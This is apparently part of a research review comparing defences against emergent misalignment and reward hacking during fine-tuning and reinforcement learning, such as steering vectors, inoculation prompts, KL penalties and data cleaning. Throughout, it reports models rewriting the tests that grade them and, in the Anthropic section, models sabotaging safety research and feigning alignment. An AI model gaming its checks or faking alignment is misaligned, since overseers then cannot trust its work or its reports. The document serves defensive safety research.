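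### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants the customers' data to have its intended effect without making the models broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets of insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice.

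They used preventative steering with an "evil" vector at a coefficient of 5, an inoculation prompt describing the model as evil and malicious, and KL regularization. Unlike Riché and colleagues, they calculated the KL penalty on the training data. They also tried a feature-distance penalty, which grows as the residual stream moves away from the starting model's, and interleaving, which mixes harmless conversations into the training data.

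Their own method is a way of choosing those conversations. They score each candidate by

s = (L_mis − L_start) / (L_start + ε),

where L_start is the aligned starting model's loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several models already misaligned by other datasets, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that misaligned models find the answer much less likely than the aligned model does. They keep the highest-scoring conversations after removing refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

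The table averages their results over the four datasets, with the harmless conversations making up 5% of the training data. "Misaligned" and "incoherent" are the percentages of answers to general questions that a judge model put in those categories. "Harmful in domain" is the percentage of answers to new questions on the training data's subject that were misaligned.

| Defence | 7B: misaligned | 7B: incoherent | 7B: harmful in domain | 32B: misaligned | 32B: incoherent | 32B: harmful in domain |
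|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 31.7 |
| KL regularization | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Random harmless data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 41.2 |
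| Selected harmless data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 40.7 |

Steering gave the strongest protection on both models, and the steered models answered general questions far more coherently than those fine-tuned without protection. But it also reduced what the models learned from the data. The loss was largest for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical advice, whose harmful medical answers fell from 64.3% to 3.2%. Inoculation prompting had little effect on the smaller model's misalignment or on what it learned from the data. On the larger model, it removed most of the misalignment and about a quarter of the harmful in-domain answers.

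Adding selected conversations gave good protection with almost no loss of in-domain learning. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that this method works best overall, though it left the 7-billion-parameter model incoherent about three times as often as steering did. Most of these scores come from single training runs. For legal advice, they report misalignment under the table's KL setting twice, as 2.2% and 3.0%, so differences of one percentage point are too small to interpret.

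### Stronger steering and lower in-domain learning

Kaczér and colleagues chose a coefficient of 5, the highest they tried, because it reduced general misalignment most consistently, but it also had the largest effect on in-domain learning. Lower coefficients on the 7-billion-parameter model gave a different balance between these two effects.

| Steering coefficient | Medical data: misaligned in general | Medical data: harmful in domain | Legal data: misaligned in general | Legal data: harmful in domain |
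|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 52.6% | 9.5% | 13.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 49.5% | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 48.8% | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 41.9% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

On medical data, a coefficient of 1.5 removed 93% of the general misalignment and left 96% of the in-domain behaviour. Stronger steering removed the last 1.3 points of misalignment but also reduced in-domain behaviour by another 20 points. As with the capital letters in Grant and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss came after most of the protection had been achieved. On legal data, general misalignment and in-domain behaviour fell together from the start, so no coefficient removed most of the misalignment with so little loss.

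At settings that give similar protection, steering had a better trade-off than KL regularization on two datasets and a similar one on the others. The comparison at fixed settings hides this. On medical data, KL regularization at λ = 0.1 left 1.6% of general answers misaligned, about the same as steering at 1.5, but harmful in-domain answers fell to 35.8%, compared with 49.5% for steering. On code, both methods could bring general misalignment below 0.5%, but steering at 1.5 left insecure code almost unchanged at 51.4%, while KL regularization halved it to 25.7%. On legal and security advice, the two methods did about equally well.

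Weak steering unexpectedly reduced coherence on the code dataset. At a coefficient of 1, 55.1% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 19.0% without steering. The rate was 50.7% at 1.5, then fell unevenly to 3.4% at 5. Kaczér and colleagues don't explain this. A model trained only on code may answer ordinary questions with code, since even training on secure code left 10.7% of general answers incoherent. Developers can't assume that a lower coefficient is always safer for coherence.

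### Is the loss of harmful advice a cost?

Steering suppressed harmful behaviour in these tests. Most developers who train a model on medical conversations want it to give good medical advice, so preventing bad advice helps them. By that standard, adding selected harmless data performs poorly, because the 7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful medical answers 52% of the time.

Kaczér and colleagues count the loss as a drawback because they take the fine-tuning company's point of view. A customer may have a legitimate reason to train a model on insecure code, such as building a tool to detect it. The narrow behaviour also stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach, so a defence that blocks it, even though every training example shows it, might block useful behaviour too.

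But it is a poor stand-in, because the narrow trait and the broad one are closely related. An evil persona vector makes a model more inclined to give dangerous advice, so under the linear model, it has less left to learn from training. The results on code fit this account. The smaller model learned to write insecure code just as often with steering at 5 as without, perhaps because subtle security flaws have less in common with open malice. The suppression on the advice datasets could therefore be spillover between two similar traits, in which case it wouldn't tell us much about how steering affects learning French or algebra.

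Riché and colleagues also object that, in this kind of test, a method that prevents all generalisation looks excellent if the wanted trait is narrow and the unwanted one is a broad version of it. Developers usually want useful behaviour to generalise, so the researchers paired each unwanted trait with a wanted one that should also appear outside the training domain.

### New arithmetic, Faroese and school maths

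Harmless tasks avoid the problem, and Kaczér and colleagues created one by changing the meanings of arithmetic symbols. At the first level above ordinary arithmetic, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Harder levels change more symbols. The model has to learn rules that contradict its earlier training, which should be difficult under any defence that keeps it close to the starting model.

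Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0% to 1% on the three levels with changed symbols. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its scores to between 30% and 38%. The model still learned with preventative steering, scoring 32% to 39%, and with inoculation prompting, scoring 34% to 38%. KL regularization prevented learning and kept the scores at 0% to 1%, because its penalty applied to the same answers that the model needed to change and pulled it back towards the old rules.

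The other task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model gave no exactly correct answers before training. Over five runs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 40.7%, inoculation prompting scored 43.2%, and the score with steering rose steadily from 42.5% at a coefficient of 1 to 48.9% at 5. The spread between runs was about one point or less, so these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

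Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting, but they say the reason is unclear and the effect might be particular to their setup. The answers appear in the passages, so part of the task is learning to copy the right words in the expected form. Chen and Arditi instead tested accuracy on new facts, which steering lowered by 14 points. The vectors also differed. A hallucination vector directly affects whether a model states unfamiliar facts, while an evil vector has little to do with reading Faroese. The two results suggest that steering reduces task performance most when the vector overlaps with what the model is supposed to learn.

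Steering did much worse when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training favours those with higher rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems three times for each method and tested it on 100 new problems. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% both without protection and with an inoculation prompt. With the evil vector, it ended at 66% with a coefficient of 1 and 38% with a coefficient of 5. The model had to write its answers with the vector switched on, and it may have produced too few good ones to learn from. In supervised fine-tuning, the correct answers are already in the data.

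### Replacing the bad answers

Cleaning a dataset can mean replacing bad answers with good ones or deleting the examples that contain them. Replacement keeps every prompt and gives the model better answers to learn from. Deletion needs only a way to recognise bad answers, but it makes the dataset smaller.

Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on good answers from the same four domains. On general questions, the models trained on this clean data gave misaligned answers at most 1.3% of the time, close to the results with steering. On questions in the training domain, clean data did far better than any defence. The table shows the share of harmful answers in three of the domains.

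| Training | Code | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 14.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Flawed data with steering | 51.3% | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Flawed data with an inoculation prompt | 53.2% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Flawed data with selected harmless data | 52.8% | 21.7% | 18.2% |
| Flawed data with no protection | 51.6% | 22.7% | 16.8% |

A developer who wants sound advice from the model would do best to replace the answers, if they can. The defences targeted general malice, though, so a vector or prompt specific to bad legal advice might have closed some of the gap. The measure is also rough, since the judge marked as harmful 14.6% of answers from a model trained only on secure code.

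Wichers and colleagues trained a model on improved data for each of their four tasks, but the improvements were of different kinds.

| Task | Data used for comparison | Change from the flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Only correct solutions | Good answers replace hacks |
| Restaurant reviews | No link between ambience and rating | A different mix of examples |
| Divisor problems | Includes corrections of users who are wrong | New situations |
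| Reddit replies | No toxic replies | Different replies |

For restaurant reviews, a developer who inoculates instead of fixing the data loses the accuracy that the best inoculation prompt did not recover. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the best of six prompts.

The hacks in the programming task contain no programming skill to learn. If a model trained on correct solutions does better than an inoculated model trained on the hacks, part of its advantage therefore comes from the extra information in its data, not from damage caused by the inoculation prompt.

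The divisor problems had no bad answers to replace, but no user in the dataset ever makes a mistake. The comparison model's training data included examples in which a user is wrong and the response corrects them. A developer checking the original examples one at a time wouldn't have found the problem, because it was an omission from the dataset as a whole.

Replacing flawed answers requires a person or model that knows the right ones. If the dataset contains expertise that the rewriting model lacks, replacement may remove it along with the flaws. Inoculation and steering keep the original responses, so they are most useful for data that is valuable and hard to rewrite.

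### Deleting the bad answers

The usefulness of deleting flawed examples depends on how much good data is left. When Wichers and colleagues trained on programs that were all hacks, deletion would have left nothing, so the options were inoculation, rewriting the programs or not training at all. In their half-and-half mixture, deletion would have left the correct half of the examples. A model may learn nearly as much from those as from the full set, in which case deletion is simple and loses little performance. Inoculation has a greater advantage when flawed examples teach something useful that the clean ones don't.

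Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared deletion with inoculation on their six pairs of traits. This is a hard case for deletion because only 5% of the examples were clean. They trained one set of models on the clean 5% alone, as if the developer had filtered out everything else, a second set on the full dataset with stratified inoculation, and a third on a completely clean version of the full dataset.

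Stratified inoculation kept substantially more of the wanted trait than deletion did, and came close to the result from training on fully clean data. The comparison is partly unfair to deletion, which left one-twentieth of the data and therefore one-twentieth of the training. The researchers therefore trained the models on the filtered data for longer, until they had processed as many examples as in the other runs. This recovered some of the wanted trait, but the answers became much worse, and in some setups many failed a check for valid responses. Repeating the same few examples about 20 times evidently did damage that training on a larger mixed dataset avoided.

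Under a standard "helpful assistant" prompt, models trained with stratified inoculation showed the unwanted trait as often as models trained on fully clean data. They showed it more often than the clean-data models across a wider range of prompts that didn't ask for the trait. With the three datasets of harmful advice, stratified inoculation led to slightly less broad misalignment than clean data did.

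These results apply to the researchers' stratified method, and their discussion doesn't directly compare deletion with standard inoculation. Standard inoculation kept less of the wanted trait than the stratified version, so any advantage it has over deletion must be smaller. Also, 95% of the examples were flawed. If only 5% were, deletion would remove very little data, and the advantage could easily disappear.

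A developer who inoculates flawed examples can also tolerate many more false alarms from a detector than one who deletes them. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 3,000 are flawed, and a detector flags 95% of the flawed ones and 20% of the clean ones. Deleting everything flagged removes 1,400 clean examples, leaving 5,600 clean and 150 flawed. Adding an inoculation prompt to the flagged examples keeps all 10,000 in training. The same 150 flawed examples go unprotected either way, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that inoculating clean examples by mistake had little effect on the results, so false alarms do less harm than they would with deletion.

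No published experiment appears to compare preventative steering with deleting the flawed examples. In both multi-method comparisons, the clean-data models learned from replacement answers, so they had as many examples as the steered models. We don't know what share of the data would have to be flawed before a model learned more from training on all of it with steering than from training on only the good examples.

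## Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, an inoculation prompt changes how a model learns from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, it also changes which answers the model learns from, because the model writes them itself. A model prompted to cheat cheats more and makes fewer honest attempts at the task. It may therefore not improve at the task, even if it never cheats after training.

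The problem is most serious for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering the tests its program must pass. Inoculation against reward hacking is already in commercial use. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic's risk reports describe inoculation in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### How the prompt changes what the model practises

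Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or a judge model gives each one a reward r. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. It can't reinforce a good answer that the model never produced. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

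Suppose a model attempts a programming exercise eight times, and any program that passes the tests earns a reward of 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Training prompt | Correct programs | Hacks that pass | Failures | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0 | 6 | Reinforces correct programs (A = +1.73) |
| Inoculation, early in training | 0 | 7 | 1 | Reinforces hacks (A = +0.38) |
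| Inoculation, later in training | 0 | 8 | 0 | None (A = 0) |

Even if inoculation works perfectly and the model never hacks once the developer removes the prompt, it would still solve the task in only two of eight attempts, because it spent its training hacking. An uninoculated model might have learned to hack everywhere and done worse, but a model trained without the loophole would have learned to program better.

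The loss should be smaller when the unwanted trait can appear alongside good work instead of replacing it. A rude answer can contain a correct program, so a model that gives rude answers during training can still get better at programming. In supervised fine-tuning, the prompt can't replace good answers with bad ones, and Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation raised the rate of correct programs in that setting.

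An inoculation prompt can change what a model tries during reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, models rewarded for dangerous advice began giving it earlier in training when they had an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny (2026) warn in *Shallow Beliefs* that inoculation can distort the answers a model learns from and speed up reward hacking.

### Arithmetic puzzles with a loophole

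The clearest evidence that inoculation can reduce performance comes from a number game. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and asked for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. It can edit both files, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept any answer.

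Training rewarded the model for passing the test. The researchers separately measured whether the answer solved the original puzzle, and they did not use this "true reward" in training. A hack is an answer that passes the test without solving the puzzle, so it earns no true reward.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. After reinforcement learning with no defence, the model cheated on 96.3% of puzzles. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with an inoculation prompt that described the loophole and explained how to use it. The resulting model cheated almost every time when given the prompt, but almost never without it. The same happened with Qwen3-8B.

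Inoculation worked very well at reducing cheating, but its results were less favourable when measured by true reward. All the defences in the table brought cheating below 20%, though the model solved puzzles better with some than with others.

| Defence | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to cheat | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered |
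| Penalty for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before fine-tuning | About 78%, the highest |

The partial recovery presumably comes from tests without the inoculation prompt, because a model that cheats on almost every puzzle with the prompt can solve almost none of them. The model had little chance to practise honest solutions once nearly all its training answers were hacks, so it may have regained arithmetic skills it already had as the cheating became tied to the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues don't test this explanation.

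Exploration can't explain every row of the table. The instructions not to cheat should have encouraged honest attempts, yet the strict version did more damage than inoculation. Khalifa and colleagues don't say why. Some of the harm from inoculation could come from an unstable training run rather than from practising the wrong thing.

A correct, honest solution earned a reward of 1, while a hack earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was between 0.25 and 0.75. Even at the smallest penalty, training therefore favoured an honest solution over a hack whenever the model found one. With the inoculation prompt, hacks and honest solutions earned the same reward.

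A developer can penalise cheating only if they can detect it. Detection is easy here, because every hack involves tampering with a file and a program can compare the files before and after. Removing the bad examples requires checking every answer for correctness, but only once, before training. Inoculation needs neither check, so it may still be the best choice when a developer knows what kind of cheating to expect but can't reliably detect it.

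### Programming problems with a loophole

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with inoculation on Qwen3-4B in two settings. In one, the model can overwrite the tests for its programs. In the other, it has medical conversations and earns part of its reward for sycophancy. The best defences performed about as well as training in an environment that the model couldn't hack.

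Inoculation was not the strongest defence in early runs of the programming test. After training, inoculated models ranged from rarely hacking to hacking almost all the time. The prompt that protected best spelled out the loophole, but it also caused the largest loss in programming accuracy, possibly because a model told about the loophole from the start spends less of its training writing real programs. However, each method had only three runs, and their results differed a lot.

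A penalty based on a perfect detector did better. It nearly eliminated hacking, and the models wrote more correct programs than models trained without the loophole. When the experimenters made the detector less accurate, performance fell because training penalized some programs that didn't exploit the loophole. A developer with a poor detector may therefore lose performance with either method.

### Production training at Anthropic

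Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on programming environments with exploitable flaws. Models that learned to exploit these flaws also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a system prompt during training that presented hacking as acceptable. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, but the models still learned to hack. Jose and Stastny describe this method as the most reliable of the defences tested.

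MacDiarmid and colleagues provide good evidence that inoculation has a safety benefit, but they did not report how it affected capability or task performance after training. They also didn't investigate how often the inoculated models hacked once the prompt was removed. A model that hacks throughout training could miss a lot of useful practice without becoming misaligned.

The loss might be modest in a large training programme if only a few of the environments have loopholes, because the model could still learn programming from the others. For that to happen, the developer would have to use the prompt only where hacking is possible, or the prompt would have to do little harm elsewhere. No published study has tested either condition in production training.

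Jose and Stastny reproduced the safety benefit with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems, with five runs per condition. By the end of training, the models that learned to hack did so almost every time. Those trained without inoculation became more misaligned, while those trained with it had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

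This experiment can't measure the exploration cost because Jose and Stastny deliberately made the test cases wrong. Correct programs fail the tests and earn no reward, so training teaches no programming skill that the prompt could displace. The safety result also isn't universal, since Jose and Stastny cite a separate replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

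### Following instructions while giving dangerous advice

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* rewards a useful skill and an unwanted trait at the same time. The researchers started from the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA, and trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations before the reinforcement learning.

Each training prompt combined a request for advice with formatting rules. For instance, a user asks for tips on a first skydive and wants an answer with no exclamation marks, a title in double angular brackets, and the word "conference" at the end of every sentence. A judge model scored how dangerous the advice was, and a program checked whether the answer followed the rules. The two scores counted equally towards the reward.

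Training lasted 2,000 steps, each with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt. The inoculated models received one of eight system prompts describing an assistant that gives dangerous advice, while the unprotected models received ordinary system prompts. The researchers then measured how well each model followed formatting rules on new requests for advice and on general questions.

Instruction following improved steadily during training and was almost the same with and without the inoculation prompt. The graphed scores are averages over three runs. The model kept nearly all this skill when the researchers removed the prompt, so conditionalization did little harm to it. Inoculation left less misalignment than the midtraining method that the researchers were mainly testing.

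But comparing the same model with and without the prompt measures only how well performance carries over when the prompt is removed. If the prompt had slowed learning, both scores would be lower by the same amount and still match. Measuring that loss requires comparing the model with models trained without inoculation.

The task was also unlikely to show a large exploration cost, because an answer can be dangerous and still follow every formatting rule. A model that practises giving dangerous advice therefore also practises following instructions. In the number game, by contrast, cheating replaced solving the puzzle. The two results are therefore compatible, and developers have more reason to worry about inoculation when the unwanted behaviour is a shortcut around the task.

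One excluded run makes the result less reassuring. The researchers left out two inoculated runs, one because they had evaluated only half of it and the other because its instruction following had collapsed. They later ran a replacement, which brought the reported runs to three. One of the five inoculated runs therefore lost the skill that the experiment was meant to measure. The inoculation prompt may not have caused the collapse, since reinforcement learning can be unstable without one, but excluding that run makes the average look better.

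The formatting skill may also have been narrow. On the IFEval test of instruction following, models trained on both tasks scored lower than models trained only to give dangerous advice, which surprised the researchers. Practice with one set of formatting rules evidently didn't improve instruction following in general. The two-task models scored lower as a group, so the result isn't evidence against inoculation in particular.

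### Writing answers under one prompt and training under another

A developer can avoid harming exploration by using the inoculation prompt only after the model has written its answers. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) call this recontextualization in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*.

In ordinary inoculation, the model writes an answer y to the inoculated prompt x′, and training adjusts the probability of y given the same x′. Leaving out the algorithm's other details, the update is

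A(y) × ∇ log p(y | x′), with y written in response to x′.

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which changing the weights raises the quantity after it fastest. Recontextualization uses two prompts:

A(y) × ∇ log p(y | x′), with y written in response to x.

Here x is an ordinary prompt or one that discourages the unwanted behaviour. The request to cheat is absent while the model generates its response, so it can't steer the model towards cheating.

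Suppose the programming model is told not to cheat and makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, one is a hack and five fail. The faulty tests reward the hack as much as the correct programs, so training reinforces all three, but as if the prompt had allowed cheating. This gives the model less incentive to learn to hack without permission. It also trains the model on two correct programs that it might not have written under ordinary inoculation.

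Anthropic cites work by Azarbal and colleagues on its research blog as evidence that inoculation during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. Kohonen argues in a forum post that developers shouldn't use ordinary inoculation against reward hacking. In Kohonen's view, inoculation is for stopping bad behaviour from spreading to new situations, and developers who want less hacking should combine recontextualization with prompts that steer the model away from hacks.

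Recontextualization could have drawbacks of its own. It trains the model on correct programs with the permissive prompt too, so the model could tie some of its new skill to that prompt. If the prompt demands cheating, training on honest answers also teaches the model to ignore an instruction, as may have happened with the polite Reddit replies. A prompt that only permits cheating should do less harm, since an honest answer doesn't disobey it.

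The few hacks that remain may also be worse to train on. A model that hacks after being told not to has disobeyed the developer, and its written reasoning may show that it intended to. Training on that answer could teach the model to disobey as well as to hack. With ordinary inoculation, the hack is consistent with the prompt.

The training is also "off-policy", which means that the model learns from answers written under one prompt, while the update is calculated under another. The more the two prompts differ, the less likely the answers may be under the second prompt, and the less closely the update matches one that would normally increase reward. A developer can limit this by using prompts that differ only in the part about cheating.

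### Preventative steering in reinforcement learning

The school maths experiment by Kaczér and colleagues appears to be the only published test of preventative steering in reinforcement learning that reports task performance. In that experiment, steering either eliminated the gain from training or left performance lower than before training.

Impaired exploration is a likely reason. If the "evil" vector made most of the model's answers wrong, GRPO would have had few correct ones to reinforce, and none in many groups. The inoculation prompt did not have this effect, perhaps because the model could be told to be evil and still solve maths problems. Alternatively, the steered model may have learned the maths but only been able to use it with the vector applied, in which case its accuracy would recover if the vector were reapplied.

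*VSPO* (2026) deliberately uses the same influence on exploration, adding steering vectors during GRPO to vary the model's answers so that training can make a desired behaviour more persistent. Because it aims to teach a trait rather than prevent one, its results don't show how much preventative steering would reduce capability or task performance.

Recontextualization suggests a way to steer with less loss of performance. The developer could leave the vector off while the model writes its answers and turn it on only to calculate the update. The model would then produce as many correct solutions as usual, and the vector could still reduce how much of the unwanted trait the model learned from them. No published experiment appears to have tried this. The skill the model learns might still depend on the vector, so the developer would have to test the model without it.
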